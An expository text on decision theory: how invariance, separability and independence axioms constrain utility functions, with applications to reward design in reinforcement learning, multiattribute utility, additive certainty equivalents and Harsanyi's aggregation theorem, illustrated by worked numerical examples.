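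Invariance under a single shift is a much weaker condition. Chudziak shows that if a discount of t euros leaves the investor's preferences unchanged, his utility can be cx + p(x) or aˣp(x) + b, where p is any continuous function that repeats every t euros. For example, if his utility is u(x) = x + sin(2πx/10), a discount of €10 would not change his preferences. But a discount of €5 could reverse his choice, because he avoids risks when the possible profits lie between €0 and €5 and seeks them when they lie between €5 and €10. Chudziak calls such functions of no use for applications. Invariance under every discount in some range, however narrow, rules them out, as does invariance under just two discounts whose ratio is irrational.

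### Scaling and other changes

A tax of 20% multiplies every profit by 0.8. Multiplying a positive profit by a constant adds a constant to its logarithm, so if we measure money on a logarithmic scale, we can reuse the result for shifts. If every tax rate in some range leaves the investor's preferences unchanged, his utility for a profit x must be linear or exponential in ln x. Since exponentials of ln x are powers of x, his utility is either c·ln x + b or c·xˢ + b.

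The following certainty equivalents show the difference between the two kinds of invariance. The second lottery adds 3 to each prize in the first, and the third doubles each prize in the first.

| Utility | Even chance of 1 or 4 | Even chance of 4 or 7 | Even chance of 2 or 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2.5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| −2^(−x) | 1.83 | 4.83 | 2.98 |
| √x | 2.25 | 5.40 | 4.5 |
| ln x | 2 | 5.29 | 4 |

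Doubling the prizes doubles the certainty equivalent for square root and logarithmic utility, but not for exponential utility. Economists say the first two have constant relative risk aversion, because the agent would give up the same fraction of the average prize to avoid a gamble at any scale. Someone with logarithmic utility would give up 20% of the average to avoid an even chance of 1 or 4, whether the prizes were in dollars or millions of dollars. Only linear utility appears on both lists, so an investor whose choices stay the same under every discount and every tax cares only about average profit.

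When outcomes can be losses as well as gains, Chudziak's general theorem shows that invariance under scaling allows utility to be one multiple of a power for gains and another for losses, as long as the power is the same. For example, someone whose utility is √x for gaining x and −2√x for losing x dislikes losing a sum more than they like winning it.

Abbas extended this method from shifts and scalings to continuous monotonic transformations in general. Many of these transformations add a constant on some scale G, and utility is then linear or exponential in G(x). For example, suppose a woman needs $10,000 a year to live on, and her preferences don't change when we multiply her income above that amount. Her utility could be ln(x − 10), where x is her income in thousands. An even chance of 11 or 14 is then worth 12 to her. Doubling the excess gives an even chance of 12 or 18, which is worth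 14. This function has hyperbolic absolute risk aversion. Abbas derives the family of functions with this property from invariance, as well as utilities that add a linear term to an exponential one.

Abbas also shows that any continuous and strictly monotonic utility function is invariant under some transformation. For example, the square root is invariant under the transformation that turns x into (√x + 1)², because this adds 1 to √x. So assuming that some transformation leaves preferences unchanged rules out almost no utility functions. The assumption is useful when we have independent reasons to think that a particular transformation, such as a tax, should not change preferences.

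A similar result holds when outcomes have several attributes and each attribute is shifted by its own amount. Chudziak and Wójcik restate this theorem of Abbas in *Periodic Solutions in Multivariate Invariance Arguments*. If no such shift changes the agent's preferences, her utility is either a sum c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ or an exponential of such a sum, up to scale and an added constant. Either way, she ranks sure outcomes by an additive scale or its reverse, which suggests treating the joining of outcomes as a shift along that scale.

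### Swapping people

Some transformations restore every outcome if we repeat them. Suppose a mother is dividing four sweets between Ann and Ben, and write (3, 1) for the outcome in which Ann gets three and Ben gets one. Swapping the children turns this into (1, 3), and swapping them again turns it back. If her preferences are invariant under the swap, applying the equation twice gives

u(x) = u(g(g(x))) = K²u(x) + KL + L.

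If she is not indifferent between all outcomes, this can hold for every x only if K² = 1. Because K is positive, K = 1, which leaves 2L = 0, so L = 0. So u(g(x)) = u(x), and the mother finds (3, 1) exactly as good as (1, 3). The same is true of any transformation that takes n repetitions to restore every outcome, such as rotating three workers through three jobs. Then Kⁿ = 1, so K is again 1, which leaves nL = 0 and therefore L = 0.

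Invariance therefore has a stronger consequence for swaps than for shifts. The investor can keep his ranking of the bonds and still be glad of the discount, but the mother must be indifferent to the swap. We can show this without utilities. If she preferred (3, 1) to (1, 3), then by invariance she would still have that preference after the children were swapped in both outcomes, so she would also prefer (1, 3) to (3, 1), which is a contradiction. The investor faces no such contradiction, because repeating a discount never returns him to the original outcome.

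Symmetry can greatly reduce the number of utilities we have to find. For example, there are six ways to give three different prizes to three people. If preferences stay the same however we rearrange the people in every outcome, all six ways have the same utility. Designers of neural networks can build this symmetry into a learned value function.

But symmetry does not determine how the mother feels about inequality. If the children get a and b sweets, her utility could be a + b, which makes every division of the four sweets equally good. It could also be a × b, which makes (2, 2) the best division, or a² + b², which makes (2, 2) the worst. None of these functions changes when the children trade places.

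Symmetry and independence together also have a controversial consequence. Suppose there is only one sweet. The mother is indifferent between giving it to Ann and giving it to Ben, so she must find tossing a coin for it no better than handing it to Ann. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is fairer, because it gives Ben a chance. A mother who agrees can satisfy the axioms only if her outcomes include how she decided who gets the sweet.

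### Adding an earlier step

Outcomes can also be histories, such as a holiday described day by day. Adding the same day, say a day in Rome, to the start of every holiday is then a transformation. It is invariant for a traveller if, whenever she prefers one holiday to another, she still prefers it when both begin with that day.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans introduced a condition of this kind, called stationarity, in 1960. Koopmans considered streams of consumption without any risk. If two streams begin with the same consumption, an agent with stationary preferences can drop that first period, move everything else one period earlier, and rank what remains in the same way. The utility of a stream then depends only on its first period and the utility of the rest:

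U(first, rest) = V(first, U(rest)),

where V increases with the utility of the rest. Without lotteries, V need not be a sum, and Koopmans needed a further separability condition to derive a discounted sum of the values of the periods. According to Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Kreps and Porteus later extended this approach to lotteries over streams.

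*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) applies the idea to the standard model of reinforcement learning. An agent moves between states by choosing actions, and the chance of reaching each next state depends only on her current state and action. A step consists of a state, an action and the state that follows. Besides the VNM axioms, the paper assumes memorylessness, which means that the agent's preferences between lotteries over what happens next don't depend on how she reached her current state.

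This is invariance under adding an earlier step, so the invariance equation applies. The scale factor and the constant depend on the step, and we can call them m(step) and r(step). If we give the empty history a utility of 0, then

u(step, then rest) = r(step) + m(step)·u(rest).

So r(step) is a reward for the step itself, and m(step) is a positive multiplier that discounts or magnifies the utility of everything after it. Koopmans's V could take many forms, but when preferences cover lotteries, it must be a constant plus a multiple of the utility of the rest.

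Suppose the traveller's holiday consists of a museum, a swim and a dinner, in that order. The museum has a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 0.9. The swim has a reward of 5 and, because it tires her, a multiplier of 0.5. The dinner has a reward of 4. The swim and dinner together are worth 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, so the whole holiday is worth 2 + 0.9 × 7 = 8.3. If she swims before going to the museum, the holiday is worth 5 + 0.5 × (2 + 0.9 × 4) = 7.8. If the utility of joined outcomes were the sum of their separate utilities, the order would not matter.

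If ten possible steps can follow each other in any order, there are 100,000 histories of five steps. The VNM axioms alone allow a separate utility for each history, but with memorylessness, the formula determines all of them from 20 numbers. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also show that the agent has an optimal policy (a rule for choosing actions) that depends only on her current state, provided the values of policies are well defined.

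Memorylessness rules out some common patterns of choice. Many people prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days. The second choice is the first with a hundred days of waiting added before it, so an agent with memoryless preferences would choose the same amount in both cases.

Most work in reinforcement learning makes stronger assumptions. If every multiplier is 1, the utility of a history is the sum of its rewards. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derive this from an axiom they call additivity. In effect, the agent must be indifferent between two gambles. The first gives an even chance of a history with an extra step in front or no history at all. The second gives an even chance of the step alone or the history alone. If the history has utility u and the step has reward r and multiplier m, the gambles are worth ½(r + m·u) and ½(r + u), so m must be 1 unless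 u is 0.

In other problems, only the final position matters. A chess player cares only about winning, unlike a gymnast, whose score depends on the whole routine. If only the start and end states of a history matter, its utility has the form φ(end) − φ(start), where φ assigns a value to each state. Any two routes between the same states are then equally good.

### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) examines exactly what this hypothesis assumes about preferences. The paper defines a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over finite histories, where each step of a history is an observation and an action.

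They point out that the hypothesis is trivially true if rewards can depend on the whole past. Given any VNM utility over histories, we can define the reward for a step as the utility of the history up to and including that step minus the utility of the history before it. But an agent would need a perfect memory of its past to compute these rewards. The interesting question is when the reward can be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the latest step.

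To answer it, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom to the VNM axioms. Write t·A for the history A with step t in front of it. The axiom, called temporal γ-indifference, says that for each step t there is a number γ between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B, the agent is indifferent between

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ), and B otherwise;
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ), and A otherwise.

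This looks obscure, but it is a way of comparing gaps in utility using only preferences. If we write out the two expected utilities and multiply by 1 + γ, the indifference becomes

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(u(A) − u(B)).

Putting t first multiplies the gap in utility between A and B by γ. Suppose A and B have utilities of 10 and 4, and t has a reward of 1 and a discount γ of 0.5. Then t·A is worth 6 and t·B is worth 3. A gamble with a 2/3 chance of t·A and a 1/3 chance of B is worth 5⅓, and so is a gamble with a 2/3 chance of t·B and a 1/3 chance of A. If γ is 1, the gambles are worth the same when both chances are one half, so the agent is indifferent to which history is delayed, even if she much prefers one of them.

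The theorem is that preferences meet all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ, each depending only on the step, with

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

for every history h. The proof takes B to be the empty history, which has a utility of 0, and defines r(t) as the utility of t alone. Substituting these into the equation for the gaps gives the result.

The fifth axiom is close to memorylessness. Bowling and colleagues describe the two as equivalent, given the VNM axioms, if γ can take any non-negative value. But a discount of 0 satisfies their axiom and violates memorylessness, because a step that ends a game makes everything after it equally good. Limiting γ to at most 1 rules out steps that give the future more weight, though memorylessness allows them.

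On this account, the discount is part of the agent's preferences, so an engineer can't choose it just for convenience. It can also vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues credit a 2019 paper by Silviu Pitis with the argument that a fixed discount cannot express all the preferences we might consider rational. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the axiom to the common case of a single constant discount. A discount can also represent a risk of stopping. Multiplying the value of the future by 0.9 at each step has the same effect on expected utility as a 10% chance that the process ends there.

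Only the unit of reward is arbitrary, as with any additive scale. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they express the same preferences.

They also note that the theorem depends on how we derive preferences between policies from preferences between histories. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if its histories are at least as good at every length beyond some point. This can leave policies unranked. For example, if one policy's total reward alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and another's alternates between 0 and 1, neither stays ahead. Abel and Ho regard this rule as one natural choice among several.

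### Preferences that no Markov reward can express

Suppose a robot on a featureless plain takes two steps, each to the left or to the right, and its designer wants both steps to go the same way. The designer's utility is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't, which satisfies all the VNM axioms. But no reward and discount for the two kinds of step can reproduce it. To rank left–left above left–right, we need

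r(left) + γ(left)·r(left) > r(left) + γ(left)·r(right),

and so r(left) must be greater than r(right). To rank right–right above right–left, r(right) must be greater than r(left). The designer's preferences are not memoryless, because which second step is better depends on the first.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem for three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies and a partial ranking of histories. It proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express, and gives efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or report that none exists. In one example, a policy is acceptable if it chooses different actions in two states. Bowling and colleagues show that this preference violates their fifth axiom, for the same reason as the robot example. In another example from the 2021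 paper, the designer accepts only one of two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. The two policies produce identical histories, so Bowling and colleagues rule out such a preference from the start.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains which sets of policies can be exactly the optimal ones for some reward. Each state must have a list of good actions, and the set must contain every policy that always picks from these lists. "Always go in the same direction" fails this test, because a policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies would also have to be optimal. Playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability fails too, because if it were optimal, always playing rock would also be optimal.

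Some designers do want agents to randomise, and often add a bonus for unpredictability to the reward. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) argues that this bonus violates the independence axiom if the axiom covers the agent's own random choices. The paper therefore applies independence only to randomness in the environment. It builds on a theorem of Pitis, which derives a reward and a discount for each state-action pair.

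Other goals violate the VNM axioms themselves. Suppose a courier wants to earn as much as possible while keeping her expected energy use within a budget. Route A earns 1 and uses the budget exactly, route B earns 2 but exceeds the budget by 1, and route C earns nothing and saves 1. She prefers A to B because B exceeds the budget. But on average, an even chance of B or C earns 1 and stays within the budget, while an even chance of A or C earns only 0.5. So she prefers the mixture with B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and show that such goals can violate continuity too.

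### Adding memory or more rewards

The usual remedy for preferences that depend on the past is to include more of the past in the state. If the robot's state records its first step, "left after left" and "left after right" become different steps, and the designer can reward only one of them. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh recommend this approach, as do Bowling and colleagues.

A reward machine organises such a memory. It is a small automaton that changes state as events happen and outputs rewards that depend on its state. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes an agent that receives a reward of 1 for delivering gold and 1.1 for delivering platinum, so the reward depends on what it collected earlier. The agent can use standard learning algorithms once the machine's state is added to its own. The original machines output fixed numbers, and the paper generalises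 them to handle noisy rewards.

Some goals can't be fully expressed as a reward, even if the agent has memory. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. It wants a high average total but pays a penalty for variance. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the penalty is three times the variance, the first plan scores 0.75 and the second scores 1, so the agent needs to remember the first reward. Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to the fifth axiom and suggest adding the first reward to the state, which makes the best policy achievable with a Markov reward. But the agent's preferences also violate independence, because it prefers a certain 2 to a certain 1, yet prefers a certain 1 to an even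 chance of 1 or 2. No reward can therefore express its whole ranking, however much it remembers.

Another approach is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases, can be characterised by a multidimensional Markov reward. Bowling and colleagues reply that gaining this extra power means violating at least one of their axioms.

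*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) shows that if we give up only continuity, rewards become lists of numbers in order of priority. If safety comes first and speed second, for example, the agent looks at speed only to break ties in safety. The equation for adding an earlier step keeps its form, but a matrix replaces the multiplier. A separate multiplier for each number would be too restrictive because it would not allow a multiple of the safety score to be added to the speed score. Such an addition does not change the ranking, since the speed scores matter only when the safety scores are equal.

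A state that records the entire past would allow a reward for any VNM preferences over histories, but the number of states would grow rapidly with the length of the history. To find how little memory is enough, Haskell merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, are equally good under every shared plan for the future, and remain equivalent after any shared next step. Haskell proves that, under certain axioms and for a finite number of periods, this gives the smallest memory that still lets us calculate a plan's value one step at a time. These axioms are weaker than those of Bowling and colleagues in one respect, since the rule for combining the present with the future need not be a sum.

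Suppose the robot now takes ten steps, and the designer wants all of them to go the same way. After nine steps there are 512 possible histories, but the robot needs to distinguish only three cases: every step went left, every step went right, or the steps were mixed and it has already failed.

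## Does the sum of the parts still rank outcomes under risk?

The shopper who values a pear at two apples has an additive scale for baskets of fruit, which we found without asking her about lotteries. If she also satisfies the VNM axioms, she has a VNM utility for the same baskets. Write v for the additive scale and u for the VNM utility. Both rank sure baskets as she does, so there is an increasing function f with

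u(x) = f(v(x))

for every basket x. Her ranking of sure baskets does not determine the shape of f.

Suppose an agent gives two goods a value of 1 each, so their total value v is 0 for neither, 1 for one and 2 for both. She can have one good for sure, or toss a coin for both or neither. The average value is 1 either way, so if her utility u equals v, she is indifferent. If instead u = 1 − 2^(−v), one good has a utility of 0.5 and both have 0.75. The toss then has an expected utility of 0.375, so she takes the sure good. If u = 2^v − 1, the utilities of neither, one and both are 0, 1 and 3, so the toss has an expected utility of 1.5 and she prefers it. Agents with these three utility functions rank sure outcomes the same way and agree that two goods are worth twice as much as one.

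So the sum of the parts always ranks sure outcomes for these agents, but the expected sum ranks lotteries only if f is linear, meaning that u = cv + b for some positive c. Several axioms about lotteries restrict f, but only some make it linear.

### Joining the same outcome to every prize

Suppose the agent's preferences between lotteries never change when we join the same sure outcome z to every prize. Joining z adds v(z) to the value of each prize, so these preferences are invariant under shifts in v. By the same argument as for money, if v takes every value in some range and f is continuous, f must be linear or exponential.

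Separability does not guarantee this kind of invariance. If f is the square root, the agent's ranking of sure outcomes is additive, but adding other goods to every prize can make her switch to the gamble, just as adding 3 to every prize did for the person with square-root utility for money.

When f is exponential, we can still calculate the utility of a whole from the utilities of its parts. If f(v) = 1 − 2^(−v), then 1 − u equals 2^(−v), so adding values multiplies these remainders:

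1 − u(x ⊕ y) = (1 − u(x))(1 − u(y)).

Each good has a remainder of 0.5. Multiplying the two remainders gives 0.25 for both goods together, so their combined utility is 0.75. The chance that two independent alarms both fail is calculated the same way, by multiplying the chances that each one fails.

To find f, we need only ask the agent what chance p of getting both goods, with neither otherwise, is as good as getting one for sure. If neither good has utility 0 and both together have utility 1, the first good adds p and the second adds 1 − p. By invariance, each further unit of value adds (1 − p)/p times as much utility as the one before. If she answers 2/3, each unit adds half as much as the one before, so f(v) = 1 − 2^(−v), up to scale. If she answers 1/2, f is linear.

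The same reasoning applies to operations that do not look like addition. Wheeler (2025), in *Function-Coherent Gambles with Non-Additive Sequential Dynamics*, studies investment returns that compound. A gain of 50% followed by a loss of 40% leaves 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original money. In general, a return of x followed by a return of y gives a total return of (1 + x)(1 + y) − 1, so the additive scale is log(1 + x). In one of the paper's examples, investment A gains 50% or loses 40% with equal probability, and investment B always gains 5%. Both gain 5% on average, but the expected value of log(1 + x) is −0.053 for A and 0.049 for B, so an investor whose f is linear chooses B.

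Wheeler recommends the expected logarithm because it determines how fast money grows over a long series of such investments. After two rounds, A turns $100 into $225, $90, $90 or $36, and only $225 is more than the $110.25 from B. But the average of the four is also $110.25, so an investor who cares about expected wealth is indifferent between A and B however often she invests. Her f is exponential, because her wealth is proportional to e^v. She and an investor who follows Wheeler agree about how returns combine, and therefore about v, so we can't tell from compounding alone which of them is right.

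### When only the separate odds matter

A stronger axiom makes f linear. Recall the woman comparing jobs, for whom $40,000 with 20 days of leave has the value 0. Raising the salary to $49,000 adds 2, and so does raising the leave to 32 days. Consider two gambles:

- an even chance of $49,000 with 32 days, or $40,000 with 20 days;
- an even chance of $49,000 with 20 days, or $40,000 with 32 days.

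Both lotteries give her an even chance of each salary and an even chance of each amount of leave, and differ only in which salary comes with which leave. Her preferences satisfy additive independence if she is always indifferent between lotteries that give the same odds for each attribute considered separately.

Peter Fishburn showed in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965) that indifference between special pairs of gambles like these makes utility a sum, with one term for each attribute. With two attributes, the proof is short. Choose a reference outcome (x₀, y₀) and give it a utility of 0. For any other outcome (x, y), indifference means that

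½u(x, y) + ½u(x₀, y₀) = ½u(x, y₀) + ½u(x₀, y),

and so u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y). The converse also holds, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, and each of those depends only on the odds for one attribute.

If the woman satisfies additive independence, her VNM utility u is an additive value function for sure jobs, just as v is. Such functions are unique up to a positive multiple and an added constant, so u = cv + b with c > 0. The expected value of the sum v therefore ranks lotteries as she does.

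The axiom is demanding, though. If her utility is 1 − 2^(−v), the expected utility is 0.47 for the first gamble and 0.75 for the second. She prefers the second because it can't leave her with both the low salary and the short leave, which seems sensible to avoid. She can have this preference without thinking that salary and leave affect each other's value, since v is still a sum.

### Lotteries over some of the attributes

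*Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (Keeney, 1971) introduced a weaker condition that allows such caution. A set of attributes is utility independent of the rest if the agent's preferences between lotteries over that set do not depend on the fixed levels of the other attributes. For example, if she prefers $44,000 for sure to an even chance of $40,000 or $49,000 when every job has 20 days of leave, she must also prefer it when every job has 32 days.

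This is another kind of invariance, so moving every job from 20 days to 32 must change her utility for salaries by a positive multiple and an added constant. If salary and leave are each utility independent of the other, her utility has the form

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂.

Here u₁ and u₂ are her utilities for salary and leave, each running from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. The constant k₁ is the utility of the best salary with the worst leave, and k₂ is the utility of the best leave with the worst salary.

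With more attributes, requiring each one to be utility independent of the rest gives a similar formula with a separate constant for every combination of attributes. Six attributes need 63 constants, although setting the utility of the best outcome at 1 fixes one of them. If every set of attributes is utility independent of the rest, most of this freedom disappears, and utility is either additive or multiplicative. The multiplicative form is

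1 + ku = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂) … (1 + kkₙuₙ),

where k is a nonzero number greater than −1 that makes the formula give u = 1 for the best outcome. The constants k₁ to kₙ determine k, so six attributes now need only six constants. If k₁ to kₙ add up to 1, utility is instead the sum k₁u₁ + … + kₙuₙ.

The multiplicative form is an exponential of a sum. To see this, take the logarithm of each factor. If k is positive, let vᵢ = log(1 + kkᵢuᵢ), so that

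u = (exp(v₁ + … + vₙ) − 1)/k.

If k is negative, let vᵢ = −log(1 + kkᵢuᵢ), so that

u = (1 − exp(−(v₁ + … + vₙ)))/|k|.

Either way, v₁ + … + vₙ is an additive value function and u increases with it.

The agent with two goods is a simple case. If we rescale her utilities so that both goods together are worth 1, each good alone is worth 2/3, so k₁ = k₂ = 2/3. The constant k must satisfy 1 + k = (1 + ⅔k)², which gives k = −3/4. Each good she has contributes a factor of 1 − ¾ × ⅔ = ½ and each good she lacks contributes a factor of 1, so the product is 2^(−v), as before.

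*Multiplicative Utility Functions* proves that with n attributes, n assumptions are enough, so an analyst need not check every set of attributes. Each assumption is about trade-offs between two attributes or lotteries over one. The paper also sketches an application to a six-attribute decision about Mexico City's airport.

Adding commuting time to the jobs shows why so few assumptions are enough. The first two are that the woman's trade-offs between salary and leave do not depend on the commute, and that her trade-offs between salary and the commute do not depend on leave. By Gorman's result on overlapping groups, she then has an additive value function v. The third assumption is that her preferences between salary lotteries do not depend on leave or the commute. Longer leave or a shorter commute adds the same amount to the v of every prize, so her preferences are again invariant under shifts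 in v, and f is linear or exponential.

If utility has no upper or lower limit, the product in the multiplicative form must take both positive and negative values. At least one factor must therefore change sign, and a negative factor reverses the agent's preferences over the other attributes. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* (1975) shows that the additive form must hold unless some preferences reverse in this way.

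### Joining independent lotteries

So far we have joined only sure outcomes, but people also hold several risks at once, such as a lottery ticket and a bet on a race. Let X and Y be the values of the ticket's and the bet's prizes on the additive scale, so that together they have the value X + Y. Let Φ(X) be the certainty equivalent of X, measured on the same scale. We can ask when the certainty equivalents of independent lotteries add, so that Φ(X + Y) = Φ(X) + Φ(Y).

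Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, answer this without assuming expected utility. They require Φ(X) to depend only on the probabilities of the possible values, and to equal c when X is certain to be c. Φ must also be monotone, meaning that if, for every level, X is at least as likely as Y to exceed it, then Φ(X) is at least Φ(Y). The mean meets all these conditions. The median is monotone, but the median of a sum of independent lotteries can differ from the sum of their medians. For example, a lottery that pays 3 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing has a median of 0. Two such independent lotteries together pay at least 3 with probability 0.64, so their total has a median of 3.

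For any number a other than 0, another function that meets the conditions is

K_a(X) = (1/a) log E[exp(aX)],

where E is the expected value. This is the certainty equivalent for an agent whose f is exponential, with negative a for someone who avoids risk and positive a for someone who seeks it. It adds up because the expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. As a approaches 0, K_a approaches the mean. As a goes to minus or plus infinity, it approaches the lowest or highest possible value.

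For our agent with f(v) = 1 − 2^(−v), a is −0.69. She finds a coin toss for 0 or 2 as good as 0.68 for sure, and two independent tosses as good as 1.36. Someone with f(v) = √v finds one toss as good as 0.5 and two as good as 1.46, so the second toss is worth almost twice as much to him as the first.

The theorem is that every Φ meeting these conditions is a weighted average of the functions K_a, which include the mean, the minimum and the maximum. The main step in the proof uses additivity to compare lotteries that monotonicity alone does not rank. In an example from Mu and colleagues, X is 1 with probability 1/3 and otherwise 0, while Y is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.6 and 0.4. Y has a slightly higher chance than X of exceeding 0.05, so monotonicity does not rank X above Y. If Z is an independent coin toss that gains or loses 0.2, then X + Z has at least as high a chance as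 Y + Z of exceeding any given level. By monotonicity, Φ(X + Z) is therefore at least Φ(Y + Z). Additivity lets us subtract Φ(Z) from both sides, so Φ(X) is at least Φ(Y).

Mu and colleagues prove that a suitable Z exists whenever K_a(X) is greater than K_a(Y) for every a, including the limits. So Φ cannot rank Y above X if every K_a ranks X at least as high as Y. They then use additivity to show that Φ must be a weighted average.

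An average of several K_a generally violates the independence axiom. Suppose a man values money lotteries by averaging the lowest prize and the mean prize. In the Allais example, he values a certain $2400 at $2400. The alternative is a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2500, 66 pay $2400 and one pays nothing. Its mean is $2409 but its lowest prize is 0, so he values it at $1204.50 and prefers the certain $2400. In the second choice, he values a 33 in 100 chance of $2500 at $412.50 and a 34 in 100 chance of $2400 at $408, so he prefers the chance of $2500. No VNM utility function allows both preferences, yet he still values the sum of independent lotteries at the sum of their separate values.

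In *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games*, Sandomirskiy and colleagues show that evaluating actions by such a Φ is compatible with expected utility only if Φ is K_a for a single finite a. The mean is one such K_a. The minimum is not, because someone who judges by the minimum alone prefers 2 for certain to 1 for certain but becomes indifferent if we mix each with the same small chance of 0, which violates independence.

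So if an agent satisfies the VNM axioms and the values of independent lotteries add up, f must be linear or exponential, just as when joining sure outcomes. If the values must also add up for lotteries that depend on each other, the value of a lottery must be its mean. Suppose one ticket pays 2 on heads and another pays 2 on tails of the same toss. Our cautious agent values each ticket at 0.68, for a sum of 1.36, but together they pay 2 for certain.

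### Separate decisions and delays

Additive values matter to organisations whose members make decisions separately. Suppose a bank has two employees. The first has our agent's exponential utility, so she chooses 0.7 for sure over a coin toss for 0 or 2. The second cares only about the mean and chooses an independent toss for 0 or 2 over 0.9 for sure. The bank ends up with 0.7 plus a toss, but if each employee had made the opposite choice, it would have had 0.9 plus a toss. Mu and colleagues assume that both employees have continuous preferences and prefer more money. They prove that separate choices between independent prospects are then guaranteed to avoid a dominated result like this if and only if the same monotone additive Φ represents both employees' preferences.

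Mu and colleagues also apply the theorem to delays, which add up when one follows another. Someone waiting for $1,000 might prefer a certain delay of one day to a 1% chance of a 100-day delay with no delay otherwise. The same person might prefer a 99% chance of a 100-day delay to a certain delay of 99 days. In each case the two options have the same average delay, so someone who always avoids risk, or always seeks it, can't have both preferences. No single K_a can therefore represent them, but the average of K₁ and K₋₁ can. Under that average, the first gamble is as bad as a certain delay of about 48 days, and the second is as bad as one of about 52 days.

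Mu and colleagues cite an experiment with five choices about delays in which 2.9% of subjects always sought risk and 12.4% always avoided it. The other 84.7% did some of each. This suggests that a single K_a fits few people, although occasional careless choices would also produce mixed answers.

### Penalising variance

The exponential functions rely on lotteries that have bounded prizes or at least thin tails. If very large losses or gains are likely enough, K_a can be infinite. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics*, finds which certainty equivalents remain when they must be finite for a much wider set of lotteries. The paper replaces monotonicity with a requirement that spreading out the prizes without changing their mean never makes a lottery better. If the lotteries include every one with a finite variance, the only additive certainty equivalents are

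Φ(X) = mean − c × variance,

where c is zero or positive. If some of the lotteries have infinite variance, as when only the mean has to be finite, c must be 0.

For bounded lotteries with a mean of 0, the amount by which Φ falls below the mean, or the penalty, depends only on variance. Whitmeyer uses an earlier result that if one such lottery has a lower variance than another, adding a suitable independent risk to both makes the first less spread out than the second. So a lottery with a lower variance can't have a higher penalty. Now imagine that X and Y had equal variances but X had the higher penalty. Any number of independent copies of X would have a lower total variance than the same number of copies of Y plus one small extra risk, so the copies of X couldn't have the higher total penalty. But the gap between their penalties grows with every copy, while the penalty for the extra risk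 stays the same, so with enough copies X's total would have to be higher, which is a contradiction.

For normally distributed lotteries, K_a is the mean plus a/2 times the variance, so the two approaches agree. In other cases, penalising variance can lead to absurd choices. With c = 0.1, a free ticket with a 1% chance of winning 1000 has a mean of 10 and a variance of 9900, so its value is −980. The agent would pay 980 to avoid a ticket that can't lose her anything. Mu and colleagues rule this out by requiring Φ to be monotone. Penalising variance also violates independence, so an agent who also satisfies the VNM axioms must have c = 0.

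### When the parts are people

An outcome for a group consists of an outcome for each of its members, so we can treat people as the parts. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that many utilitarians have used to argue for adding up people's utilities. Suppose each member's preferences between lotteries satisfy the VNM axioms, and so do the preferences of whoever decides for the group. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. The group's VNM utility is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant.

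The indifference assumption means that the group's expected utility depends only on its members' expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries averages each member's expected utility and the group's in the same proportions. The function from the members' expected utilities to the group's therefore preserves averages, so it must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

Keeney (1974), in *A Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility*, derives the same sum by treating each member's utility as an attribute. If the group follows the preferences of two members when the utilities of all the others are fixed, the group's utility is additive or multiplicative. To rule out the multiplicative form, Keeney adds the condition that the group must be indifferent whenever those two members are. Keeney remarks that this condition is powerful because it treats the "balance" of utilities among people as unimportant.

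For example, suppose a mother can toss a coin to decide either whether Ann and Ben both get a sweet or neither does, or which one of them gets a sweet. Each child has an even chance of a sweet either way, so if they care only about their own sweets, both are indifferent between the tosses. By Harsanyi's theorem, the mother must be indifferent too. But she might prefer the first toss because it guarantees that the children end up equal. The multiplicative form allows this. For instance, if the utility is 1 when both get a sweet, 0.4 when only one does and 0 when neither does, the first toss is worth 0.5 and the second 0.4. A defender of Harsanyi can object that the first toss is better for neither child, so the mother has to hold that equality matters even when it benefits nobody.

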